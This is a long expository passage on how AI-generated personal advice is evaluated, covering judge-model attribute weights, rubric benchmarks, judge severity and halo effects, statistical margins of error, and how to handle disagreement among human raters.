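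If the weights don't suit a purpose, one can change them without retraining the judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to the preferred replies in three-quarters of each collection. On the remaining quarter, average agreement with the preferred replies rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain was about 4 percentage points without RM-Bench, a collection that made the task unusually easy because its preferred replies had a distinctive style.

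Reweighting needs relatively few examples. With 256 labeled pairs from each collection, it beat fine-tuning on all four judges that Cao and colleagues tested with both methods. With all the training data, fine-tuning did better on three of the four. Fine-tuning can also improve how a judge processes the replies, and it doesn't require the assumption that qualities simply add up.

Using the six most heavily weighted attributes for each judge and collection, instead of all 87, lowered accuracy on these four judges by only 0.6 to 1.4 points. It would also reduce the number of requests needed to compare a new pair in both orders from 174 to 12. But Cao and colleagues needed the full list to find out which six to keep, and a list chosen for one collection might work poorly for another.

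None of these gains shows that the judges became better at recognizing good advice. The collections are mostly general questions and answers, and their labels come from people, AI models or benchmark rules. Stanford's collection of Reddit comments is probably the closest to advice. There, judges that reached opposite verdicts agreed on 87.4% of attribute comparisons, slightly more than average.

The evidence about people is even more limited. Seven raters judged 23 pairs, 21 of them selected because the models disagreed, and compared each pair on two or three attributes. In those 21 pairs, they agreed on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons. Cao and colleagues had chosen cases with easy-to-see differences, and the raters picked a winner before considering the attributes, which may have influenced their answers. The results show that people can agree about qualities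 while disagreeing about the winner, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Replies A and B under different weights

We can use the same formula to work through the disagreement over the job offer. Reply A has more empathy and Reply B is more practical, so d is +1 for empathy and −1 for practicality. We leave out every other quality and set b to 0.

If empathy has a weight of 2 and practicality a weight of 1, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, and the probability that A wins is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the weights are 1 and 2, the sum is −1 and the probability is 27%. Both judges see the same replies and agree on which is warmer and which is more practical. An asker who doesn't need more sympathy might give empathy a weight of 0. With practicality still at 2, the probability that A wins would fall to 12%.

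The result depends on the size of the weights as well as their ratio. Weights of 4 and 2 also count empathy twice as much as practicality, but they give A an 88% chance. Larger weights describe a more decisive judge, whose choices depend less on chance or on qualities that nobody measured.

The formula also ignores how far apart the replies are. Reply A would get the same +1 for empathy whether it was slightly warmer or the only one to mention the mother's illness. Cao and colleagues asked the judges how large each difference was but didn't analyze their answers. They also acknowledge that a judge may weigh qualities differently depending on the question, which one fixed set of weights can't capture.

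Firm requirements don't fit into a weighted sum. A judge might find reply C more empathetic and creative than B because it lets the asker stay with their mother and take the job. If empathy has a weight of 2, creativity 1, and meeting the asker's conditions 2, the sum is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so C beats B 73% of the time even though it relies on remote work, which the new employer doesn't allow. Raising the weight on conditions would fix this case, but enough other advantages could still outweigh it. It is safer to check the requirements first and weigh only the replies that pass.

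### Who may set the weights

A developer who asks a judge model only which reply is better accepts the model's weighting of the qualities of advice without seeing it. Replacing the judge with a newer version could then change the standard for good advice. Naming the qualities in the instructions doesn't fully solve this, because the judge still has to decide how much each one matters.

Developers can instead fit the weights to human choices, but the weights then reflect the priorities of the people who made those choices. If AdvisorQA's weights were fitted to forum votes, they would favor creative tips and give little importance to ethics. Professional advisers might choose differently from the people they advise. *Extending advice response theory to the advisor* compares how 130 pairs of advisers and recipients judged the same advice. The advisers rated some aspects of the advice more favorably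 than the recipients did and put more importance on the absence of drawbacks.

The gap between the students' ratings and their intentions showed that the choice of target matters as much as the choice of people. A developer who wants advice to leave people better off would need to fit the weights to how people fared later, which neither ratings nor intentions measure.

When a trade-off mainly affects the person asking for advice, that person has the best claim to set the weights, and may also have criteria that no general list includes. A benchmark can publish its scores for each quality so that readers can apply their own weights. It could also show how much a ranking changes under several reasonable sets of weights.

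That claim has limits. The tenant who wants to trick a landlord with a fake family heirloom may not care about ethics, but the landlord would be harmed. A false statement also remains false even if the asker gives accuracy a weight of zero. Developers therefore have to set minimum standards for factual accuracy and avoiding harm to others, and they should state them openly so people can dispute them.

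## Written criteria and the errors made in applying them

Developers can state their standards for advice openly by writing a rubric, a list of criteria that each answer either meets or fails. A rater or judge model checks each answer against the list, and the answer's score is usually the share of the available points it earns.

### How a rubric works

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo et al., 2026) contains rubrics for 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, adapted from Reddit posts. Each criterion is worth one, two, three or five points. An answer earns points for including something useful (a positive criterion) or for leaving out something false or harmful (a negative criterion).

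One question is about Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. The asker wants to know why a Tor "bridge" hides the fact that someone is using Tor, since governments can look for bridges too. The rubric has five criteria about facts:

| The answer says that | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A full list of bridges is hard or slow to get | Positive | 5 |
| Certain connection methods disguise Tor traffic | Positive | 5 |
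| Governments can find and block bridges | Positive | 3 |
| Governments can easily block every bridge connection | Negative | 3 |
| Bridges don't hide the use of Tor | Negative | 5 |

An answer that misses only the first criterion earns 16 of the 21 points, or 76%. An answer that says nothing about bridges still earns 8 points, or 38%, because it makes neither false claim. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the rubric. The 18 models that Meiklejohn and colleagues tested averaged 82%, and one answer in ten scored below 65%.

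These five criteria can't be used for any other question. Meiklejohn and colleagues also added the same "delivery" criteria to every rubric, such as tone, simplicity and relevance. Fixed qualities like these, or the seven values in AdvisorQA, allow comparisons across questions, but judge models seem to be worse at applying them. The judge model's scores correlated with the researchers' own at 0.96 on the factual criteria and 0.78 on the delivery criteria.

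*PRBench* (2025), which tests models on professional questions in finance and law, has two rules for criteria. The first is that each criterion should cover exactly one thing, and the second is that most readers should agree on whether an answer meets it. "Is kind and practical" breaks the first rule, and "is wise" breaks the second. *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests research reports on real-life tasks, averages about 20 criteria per task and marks each one as an explicit request or a reasonable but unstated requirement. Unstated requirements are common in personal advice. For example, someone who asks about lending money to a brother probably wants to be able to pay the rent afterward, even if they don't mention it.

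Experts seem to write better criteria than language models do. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, reports that expert criteria raised the accuracy of judge models by about 27% compared with model-written criteria. The model-written criteria focused on things like format and length and neglected whether a task was feasible. A model-written rubric for the job offer might reward headings and numbered steps but omit the fact that the employer doesn't allow remote work.

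### A rubric for the job offer

Here is a short rubric for the job offer in another city, applied to the three replies:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't rely on remote work, except by suggesting that the asker request an exception | Required | Met | Met | Not met |
| Takes the mother's illness into account | 3 | Met | Met | Met |
| Gives a step to take before answering the employer | 3 | Met | Met | Not met |
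| Makes no false claim about employment law | 3 | Met | Met | Met |
| Acknowledges how hard the choice is | 2 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Suggests finding out what care the mother needs | 2 | Not met | Met | Not met |

Reply C fails because it doesn't meet the first criterion, which every reply must meet to pass and which carries no points. If that criterion were worth five points instead, a longer version of reply C that comforted the asker and listed some steps could fail it and still earn 13 of 18 points, or 72%.

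Replies A and B each earn 11 of 13 points. They tie only because the last two criteria are worth the same number of points, and the asker didn't indicate which should count more. Adding criteria would not settle this. A criterion about the cost of care would favor B and one about the mother's own wishes would favor A, so the rubric's author would decide the winner by choosing which to add. Weights for qualities have the same problem. Criteria fitted to a particular asker might separate A from B, but a general rubric can still show that both are good enough.

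A rubric for subjective advice also has to allow different conclusions. A criterion such as "recommends staying near the mother" would penalize every sensible reply that recommends going. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had 13 models write rubrics for 500 moral dilemmas and told them that criteria should reflect "what most good responses would include, not just one specific line of argument".

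### Finding the step that failed

A rubric shows which criteria an answer missed, but not why the advice went wrong. In November 2026, Hallak and colleagues proposed a way to find out for product advice. They divide the task into six parts:

1. **Facts** are what the asker said, such as needing six seats.
2. **Assumptions** are what the model added. If the asker mentions harsh winters, the model may reasonably ask about snow, but it can't conclude that the car must have all-wheel drive.
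3. **Requirements** are conditions that the product must meet.
4. **Preferences** are things the asker would like, such as low running costs.
5. **Candidates** are the products the model considers.
6. **Choice** means discarding candidates that break a requirement and ranking the rest.

Within these parts, Hallak and colleagues list 19 possible failures. For example, a model may correctly note that the asker needs six seats but then look for cars with at least five. A model could produce reply C by overlooking the employer's rule, or by noting the rule but keeping an option that breaks it. The remedy for overlooking the rule is to read the question more closely, and the remedy for keeping a prohibited option is to check the final answer.

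So far this is more a list of things to look for than a working test. Hallak and colleagues built trial versions of the automatic checks, but the one for invented facts flagged 59% to 99% of answers, depending on the model, and a simple paraphrase can trigger it. They therefore draw no conclusions about which failures are most common.

Checking answers against outside records was more dependable but worked for only a small share of answers. Hallak and colleagues took 149 requests that specified a car's drivetrain or transmission and collected three answers to each request from each of seven models. They could confirm whether the recommended car met the requirement in only 390 of the 3,129 answers, because the right record often depends on the exact version of the car and the country where it is sold. The car did not meet the requirement in 34 of those 390 answers.

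Those 34 failures are a minimum, and the true failure rate is unknown because the answers the researchers could check may not be typical. Half of the 34 came from one small model, Mistral-14B. GPT-5 and Claude Opus had no confirmed failures, but the researchers could check only 80 of GPT-5's 447 answers and 44 of Claude Opus's 447. In a similar test of how headphones connect, they could check 795 of 924 answers and found no failures. The share of answers an audit can check therefore depends heavily on the requirement. A reader can more easily tell from a reply's text whether it relies on remote work than whether the asker can afford care for their mother.

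### Community recommendations as reference answers

Hallak and colleagues also tested whether products recommended by Reddit users could serve as reference answers. The seven models' car recommendations matched the community's top choice 5% to 7% of the time, and any product the community had mentioned 21% to 25% of the time. This could mean that the models gave bad advice, or that the community had missed many good cars.

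Six models each chose between their own car recommendation and a community one, presented in both orders without saying where either came from. When the two cars differed, the models chose the community's car in both orders only 1.9% to 6.5% of the time. In the same test with laptops, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 chose the community's product about 11% and 10% of the time.

This doesn't show that the models' own choices were better, because a model can repeat a mistake when it judges its own recommendation. Llama-8B had the lowest rate, 1.9%, but it picked whichever car came first in about a quarter of the comparisons. Still, the community recommendations are weak reference answers. The typical reply scored only one or two, and the automatic extraction sometimes included products that people had mentioned as a comparison or criticized.

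For laptops, Llama-70B usually listed a product the community recommended but often chose a different one, which helps explain the low agreement. When it listed up to 40 laptops for each request, 95.5% of the lists included a community recommendation. When it then had to choose from those lists, it picked a community recommendation only 47.0% of the time.

### Fixed lists of errors and behaviors

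Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FINEST*, apply the same ten types of error to every question. They designed the list for sensitive questions in Korean, such as whether terminally ill people should have a right to euthanasia. The errors fall into three categories:

- **Content:** neglecting some social groups or opinions, violating social norms, or making definite predictions about the future.
- **Logic:** skipping a step, contradicting oneself, going off topic or repeating things.
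- **Appropriateness:** not answering the question or ignoring its context.

Oh and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the sentences that contained errors in 30,000 replies and score each reply from 1 to 7 in three categories. It found a content error in 73% of sentences, mostly for neglecting other opinions, and a logic error in more than half. Yet the average category scores were between 4.87 and 5.28, which seem fairly good. The two measures could give readers quite different impressions of the same replies.

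When GPT-4o revised the replies using the detailed evaluations, people preferred the revised versions in 88% of comparisons. Feedback that paired scores with a written justification worked best, reducing the share of sentences with appropriateness errors by up to 33%.

FINEST doesn't cover personal advice, and its list would need changes to do so. A reply on euthanasia should probably respect several opinions, but someone who asks whether to take a job may want a recommendation, which a strict judge could count as neglecting the other option.

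MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a much longer list of 460 desirable and 349 harmful behaviors in 14 areas, including career and finance, social relationships, and agency and purpose. A language model plays a teenager or an adult who pursues a hidden aim over several messages, and a judge model decides whether the tested model showed one particular behavior. Testing ten models on six scenarios per behavior produced 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviors in 68.7% of tests but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%.

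In one conversation, a model offered a balanced way to think about a job decision, but told the user to turn the job down when they pressed for a definite answer. MIT Media Lab presents this as a failure that a test of single replies would miss. Others might see it as a straight answer to a direct question. A criterion for protecting the user's own judgment can conflict with one for giving usable help, and benchmark designers have to decide between them.

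Experts checked ImpactBench at several stages. They agreed with the judge model's verdict in 80.5% of assessments and disagreed in 6.9%. The majority of an outside panel agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases, but panel members often disagreed with each other. Their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 across behaviors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. MIT Media Lab warns that ImpactBench scores come from stress tests, so they don't measure how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use or how it affects people.

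### Do rubrics cover everyday personal advice?

Rubric benchmarks cover parts of everyday personal advice, but none described here combines ordinary personal questions on many topics with criteria written for each question. ImpactBench tests one behavior at a time. HelpBench leaves relationship advice unscored by design, even when the asker wants it. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes 405 everyday tasks with 5,348 criteria, but the tasks test how well a model learns from scattered messages, notes and activity records.

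For *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas, with at least 20 for each dilemma. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) took 200 everyday, first-person dilemmas from MoReBench in which someone asks an AI for advice, such as whether to refill a water filter shared with housemates or get to work on time. However, MoReBench mostly grades moral reasoning, and many personal questions, such as whether to change careers, are not mainly moral.

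Ariel and Laban's benchmark has the best coverage of topics. Its scenarios span nine domains, including careers, relationships, money and parenting, and each includes a stated goal and any hard constraints. Raters give each reply three separate scores from 0 to 3, for whether it advances the goal, whether it deals with the constraints, and whether it offers comfort instead of help. Ariel and Laban never average these scores.

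For the third score, raters imagine deleting every purely supportive sentence and judge what is left. If it is noticeably thin, as it might be for reply A, the reply gets a 2, which counts as a failure. The separate scores also show differences between topics. Across 18 models, among replies tested for this failure, comfort or validation replaced help in 14.1% of those about relationships, 13.0% of those about careers, and 2.8% of those about legal matters.

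The same three scales apply to every scenario, so they can't measure whether a reply makes the specific points that a good answer to each one needs. Ariel and Laban also don't check whether the advice is correct. Judge models are a weak substitute for human raters here. They agreed with two outside raters at 0.72 on constraints but only 0.49 on whether comfort had replaced help, whereas the two raters agreed with each other at 0.89 and 0.79.

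### Severity, halo and new versions

A good rubric can still produce bad scores if the judge model applies it badly. The most thorough test of judge models uses student essays, where researchers can compare the models with human markers. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judge models score 977 Portuguese essays three times each, and 11 of the models also scored 1,400 English essays.

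The judges differed most in severity, which is how high or low they mark compared with people. On the Portuguese essays, scored out of 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below. But all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether a judge ranks essays in the same order as people do, so it doesn't reflect differences in severity.

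A judge's severity matters a great deal for the acceptable set, which needs a pass mark, but less when one judge compares two chatbots, because it marks both down. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the essays in the sample passed on their human scores but failed under one severe judge. After Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to correct the judge's average, these wrongful failures fell to 10% of essays, but another 16% now passed wrongly. To correct a judge of advice this way, somebody would first have to collect human scores and decide whose standards they should reflect.

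Severity also changes when a company updates its model. It shifted in all five pairs of older and newer models that Sunkavalli compared. In the largest shift, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched judges between two evaluations could mistake this for a sharp decline in quality. Such changes are fairly easy to detect, since scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would reveal four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time.

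Halo effects are a more direct threat to fine-grained metrics, because they make the scores for separate qualities less distinct. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so some correlation between these scores is legitimate. Sunkavalli therefore measured the correlation that remained after accounting for the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity. For six of the cheaper judges, scoring each quality in a separate request roughly halved the median remaining correlation, from 0.31 to 0.16.

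Human raters show halo effects too. On one set of English essays, the figures were 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained raters and 0.19 for the median judge model. On another, they were 0.53 and 0.59 for the raters and 0.37 for the median judge. An earlier comparison found stronger halo effects in the models, but it used different essays for the people and the models, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. There is no good evidence that judge models are more prone to halo effects than trained people.

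### One criterion at a time

Scoring each criterion in a separate request reduces halo effects but costs more. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive judge models score essays, dialogues and chatbot replies that people had already rated, both one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once. Judging the whole rubric at once cost about 45% less for OpenAI's and Google's models and 18% less for DeepSeek's, though a change in how requests reached DeepSeek's model may have affected its figure.

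The study's main conclusions were the same in both modes. Rao and Callison-Burch measured accuracy, cost and shared errors but not halo, so this doesn't contradict Sunkavalli's result. If a developer needs only a total, a single request covering the whole rubric may be good enough. Separate requests are better for anyone who wants to report empathy and practicality as distinct qualities.

In both modes, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings on all seven sets of texts with graded criteria. On HelpSteer2, agreement was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between the judges and people. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. When Jev was confidently wrong on these sets, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been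 independent.

Asking several judge models is therefore a weaker check than it seems. Their median verdict was never significantly better than the best single judge's. Some of these shared "errors" may come from the wording of the criteria, because the judges read the researchers' version while the human raters followed the original instructions. A developer would still need human ratings to discover that the judges' verdicts differ from people's.

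### Repeatable verdicts and correct ones

Judge models don't always give the same verdict twice. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 open models rate each reply ten times. Even the most consistent models gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and some only 40% to 50%. These models are old now, but newer ones also vary. In a small check by Rao and Callison-Burch, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict twice in 71 of 82 cases.

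The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the reply that GPT-4 judged better a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and the same score as the other reply in about 42%. Girrbach and colleagues reduced this problem by taking an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives a 4 a probability of 0.6 and a 5 a probability of 0.4, the rating is 4.4. This also removes the randomness of drawing a single score.

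Averaging repeated ratings makes scores more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Sunkavalli's judges needed at most two repeats to produce consistent scores. Yet on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge agreed less closely with a human rater than a second human did.

Some reliability statistics from educational testing can also mislead. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined KR-20, which measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no items ranks test-takers. Here the items are a rubric's criteria, and chatbot answers take the place of test-takers. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten criteria for which Zhu knew the correct verdicts. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same as Claude, so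 the 0.52 does not show how accurate Claude was.

KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, it could range from 0.01 to 0.68 for judges with the same 4.72% error rate. Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects each criterion, which requires a sample with correct labels. Claude accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which ones to rewrite.

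### The cost of detail

Even with a perfect judge, each part of a fine-grained score rests on fewer questions than the total. If a share p of n answers meets a criterion, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 questions and a share near 50%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If the questions are split evenly over nine domains, each has about 111, and the margin is about 9 points. A topic that makes up 5% of the questions has only 50, for a margin of about 14 points. The gap between two models has wider margins, about 4 points overall and 13 per domain, if each model answers a separate sample of questions. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows these margins.

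A margin of error of 3 points in every domain would take about 9,000 questions. The raters for TuringAdvice cost roughly $2 per question in 2020, so having people judge them all would cost about $18,000 per model.

More scores also mean more false alarms. Suppose a developer makes 63 comparisons between two equally good models, covering seven qualities in each of nine domains. At the usual 5% threshold, about three will look significant by chance (63 × 0.05 = 3.15). If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 96%. Halo effects make the comparisons less independent, so false alarms tend to come in groups.

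A developer can choose a few comparisons in advance or require stronger evidence for each. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.05/63, or about 0.0008. Rao and Callison-Burch made 27 comparisons between Jev and the judge models. Eight looked significant at first, but only four still did after a correction of this kind.

Adding questions reduces random error but not the judge's consistent errors. Suppose half of a model's replies meet a criterion, and the judge makes errors at the rates Zhu measured. It will accept nearly all of the replies that meet the criterion and about a tenth of the others, giving the model a score of 55%. This 5-point error is larger than the margin of error for 1,000 questions, and it would be just as large with a million. If 90% of another model's replies meet the criterion, the judge will report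 91%. The measured gap between the models is therefore 36 points instead of 40, and only a sample with correct labels would show that the judge caused the difference.

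## When people differ over which advice is good

To find a judge model's errors, developers need some answers with correct labels. Careful readers will nearly always agree on whether a reply to the job-offer question relies on remote work. They may well disagree on whether reply A, the warm one, is better than reply B, the plan. As Cao and colleagues saw in their small test with people, raters can agree about the qualities of two replies and still prefer different ones. Somebody then has to decide whose verdict counts, and there are three main candidates:

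- **An acceptable set** treats every reply that is good enough as a success, so A and B both pass and only C, the one that relies on remote work, fails.
- **The preferences of a named community** put the replies in an order, which can change with the community. A careers forum might prefer B, and a forum for people who look after their parents might prefer A.
- **The asker's own criteria** favor whichever reply does more of what this person wants from advice.

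Many evaluations use none of these and take the majority verdict of whichever raters they hired. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on how people label data for machine learning and criticize the field for treating disagreement as noise to remove. They also argue that some poorly paid raters, afraid of losing income, give the answer they think the client wants, so part of the agreement in such data may be artificial.

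### Who loses the vote

Suppose 100 people choose between two replies to each of ten questions, and every vote splits 60 to 40. The same 40 people could be in the minority every time, or each person could be in the minority four times.

| | Same 40 people always lose | Losses rotate |
|---|---|---|
| Winning reply's share of each vote | 60% | 60% |
| Average number of wins per person | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
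| Wins for the person who wins least | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The majority score and the split on each question are identical in both cases, so researchers need a record of who cast each vote to tell them apart. They can then count how often each person's preferred reply won and compare the spread with chance. If everyone had a 60% chance of being in the majority on each of ten questions, about 5% of people would be in the majority three times or fewer, but only about one in 10,000 would never be in it.

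A majority verdict can represent some raters much worse than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual raters with the majority verdict in eight labeling tasks. When people judged whether texts were positive or negative, the majority verdict had very low agreement with about a third of the raters, more than 450 people. When they looked for joy in a text, it matched most raters about equally well. Some of the outvoted third may have been careless or misunderstood the task, so they may not all hold a minority view. Often the data don't allow anyone to check. Jha, who compared expert and crowd verdicts, had to set aside two of four collections because one never had two people rate the same item and the other didn't identify its raters.

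Voting theorists study the same problem under the name "perpetual voting". *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) gives the example of friends who go out together every week and always end up at the pizza place because most of them like pizza. One remedy is proportionality, where each option wins in proportion to its share of supporters. Another, discussed in *Perpetual Voting* (2021), is to limit "dry spells", or how many times in a row a person can lose.

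This kind of fairness can lower the average number of wins. If the same 60 of 100 people always favor one kind of reply, proportionality would give each of them six wins out of ten and each of the other 40 people four. The average would be 5.2 wins, down from 6 under majority rule. The friends face this trade-off only because they have to eat in the same place. A chatbot can give different people different advice, so it could in principle give all 100 the reply they prefer, but training it on a single majority score loses this advantage.

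Losing a vote is also less serious if the winning reply is good enough for the loser, which the votes can't show.

### Asking what people would accept

To find an acceptable set, researchers can show people several replies and ask whether each one is acceptable. A reply belongs to the set if enough people accept it. This method suits advice well because people don't have to choose between two replies when both would help. It also directs developers' attention to replies that fail, where improvement matters most.

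The main objection is that an acceptable set doesn't measure how good its replies are. A dull but harmless reply counts the same as an excellent one, and lenient raters can accept almost anything. The threshold can also let the majority outvote a minority again. If 90% of a 40-person minority accept a reply but only 20% of the other 60 people do, 48% accept it overall, and it narrowly fails a majority threshold. Requiring majority support in at least one group would admit the reply, but would also let any group admit bad advice. Checks for accuracy, firm requirements and harm to others therefore have to come first.

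In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected judgments of this kind in Malaysia. They argue that people there can accept different answers because they approach a question from different cultural, historical or regional "frames". For example, someone asked when the country became independent could answer 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

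The researchers used topics from Malaysian forums and podcasts to generate questions about matters such as showing solidarity with Gaza at work. Three language models each replied to every question. The final data covered 107 questions and 20 participants, three of whom were randomly assigned to each question. Participants marked each reply acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They could accept any number of the three replies, including none.

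On 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two of the three raters accepted two or more of the replies. A system that keeps only the most accepted reply would discard the others, which Chua and colleagues call "hidden consensus". They conclude that several valid frames often coexist and that choosing a single winner hides them. (Their "hidden consensus" differs from the one that Cao and colleagues found among judge models.)

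### Is 79% more than chance?

The participants were generous. They accepted 625 of the 963 replies they rated, or 64.9%. Suppose that every acceptance had been the toss of a weighted coin that came up "acceptable" 64.9% of the time, whatever the reply and whoever the rater. With p = 0.649, the probability that at least two of three raters accept a particular reply is

$$q = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.717$$

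and the probability that at least two of the three replies get such a majority is

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = 0.805$$

Coin tosses would therefore produce "hidden consensus" on about 80% of questions, slightly more than the study found. They also come close to its other results:

| | Observed | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with two or more replies accepted by a majority | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Questions with two or more replies accepted by all three raters | 21.5% | 18.3% |
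| Rater accepted all three replies | 26.5% | 27.3% |
| Rater accepted two | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Rater accepted one | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| Rater accepted none | 1.9% | 4.3% |

Chua and colleagues also report that choosing a single winner for each question changed which reply looked strongest. The reply in position A won on 57 questions, B on 36 and C on 14, even though B had more acceptances than A (220 against 212). But on 44 questions, replies tied for the most acceptances. If ties went to whichever reply came first, and each reply were accepted at random at its position's overall rate, A, B and C would win about 58, 35 and 14 questions. Tie-breaking therefore probably explains A's lead, which is a good reason to distrust single-winner scores but is unrelated to culture.

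The researchers considered whether some people simply accept everything. They found that participants who accepted more replies were no less likely to side with the majority. Random ratings would give the same result, because once a rater accepts a reply, only one of the other two raters has to accept it to make a majority. That would happen 88% of the time, however many replies the first rater accepted.

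The written reasons are better evidence for frames. On the question about Gaza, for example, two raters accepted a reply that balanced moral principle with career obligations, although a more pragmatic reply had won. But Chua and colleagues give only a few such examples, and a rater could praise a balanced, realistic reply without having a distinct cultural outlook.

When the study let people accept more than one reply, they did so in 70% of cases. A forced choice would have hidden this, so the result supports using acceptable sets for advice. It doesn't show that raters hold different frames, because the totals would look the same if they shared one.

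### Telling frames from generosity

A better test would check whether different groups accept different replies. Suppose two equally large groups judge two replies, and each reply has an overall acceptance rate of 65%. If people are merely generous, both groups accept each reply 65% of the time. If the groups have different frames, one might accept the first reply 90% of the time and the second 40% of the time, while the other does the reverse.

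If people differ only in generosity, two people give the same verdict on a reply 54.5% of the time, whether or not they belong to the same group. If they differ in their frames, two people agree 67% of the time when they belong to the same group and 42% when they don't. The ratio of same-group to different-group agreement is 1 in the first case and about 1.6 in the second, although the overall acceptance rates are identical.

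Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, use a ratio of this kind with more refined measures of agreement. They divide the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. To test whether the result could be due to chance, they shuffle the group labels among the raters many times and count how often the shuffled data give a ratio as extreme as the real one.

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the method to safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, each judged by the same 104 people, and to offensiveness ratings of social media posts, with about 24 raters per post. Three raters per question, as in the Malaysian study, are far too few to compare groups within a question. Researchers also have to choose the right groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues mention an earlier study in which safety ratings differed little by race or gender alone but did differ between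 combinations of the two.

A suitable experiment on advice would have dozens of people from each group judge the same replies. The researchers would write down the frames, and which replies belong to each, in advance. The experiment should include some plainly bad replies, such as C, to identify people who accept everything. It should also repeat some questions a week later, because a view that changes within a week is weak evidence of a lasting frame.

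### The standards of a community

A developer can also give up on a universal standard and score advice by what a particular community likes. The developer can then show whose taste a score reflects by labeling it "preferred by members of a personal finance forum" instead of "preferred by humans." Communities can also have useful norms that outsiders wouldn't know. On Reddit, AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources, while the History forum takes similar questions without that rule.

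In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) put the name of the forum in front of each question, both when training a model to imitate replies and when training it on which replies people preferred. The trained model can answer the same question differently depending on the forum name.

Their data contain about 1.4 million pairs of Reddit comments from 187 forums, grouped into science, finance, history, politics and gender. They applied the same timing filter as Stanford's dataset and also required the preferred comment to have at least twice as many upvotes as the other. They report that human raters preferred the tailored answers, that automatic measures scored them higher, and that naming the wrong forum made the answers worse.

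Yet the forum's name hardly helped to predict votes. Before the main experiment, the researchers trained reward models with and without it and tested how often each picked the preferred comment:

| Forums | Without forum name | With forum name |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gender | 63.3% | 64.5% |

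The gains range from 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. Communities may agree about good answers more than expected, or the wording of a question may already reveal where it was posted. The reward model, a small version of Llama 2, may also have been too weak to use the information. The data can't show which explanation is right because the two comments in a pair come from the same thread, so two communities never vote on the same pair. Showing identical replies to members of both communities would be a much more direct test.

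The main difficulty with the approach is that members of a community may not share its majority's values. A forum can have its own 60/40 split, with the same members outvoted each time. Many askers also belong to several communities that would advise them differently. A nurse with an ill mother could take the job-offer question to a nursing forum, a carers' forum or a religious one, and somebody would have to choose among them.

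### Grouping raters by how they vote

Researchers don't have to rely on forums or demographic labels to find people with similar standards. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group raters by their ratings alone:

1. For every pair of raters, find the items that both of them rated and calculate how often they agree, corrected for chance.
2. Treat low agreement as a large distance between the two raters.
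3. Use a clustering algorithm to put raters who are close together into the same group.
4. Take a majority vote within each group, so that every item can have several labels instead of one.

For instance, the method divided the eleven raters of a collection of Nigerian Pidgin texts into groups of three, three and five. A model can then learn each group's judgments separately, which takes far fewer resources than learning each individual's.

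Belay and colleagues generally set the number of groups to the smallest number of raters on any item, so if every item has three raters, there are three groups. The algorithm will return three groups even if people hold only two viewpoints or rate at random. Members of a group will also agree with one another on the ratings used to form it, because the algorithm grouped them by that agreement. A fair check would test whether members still agree more with their own group than with the others on new questions.

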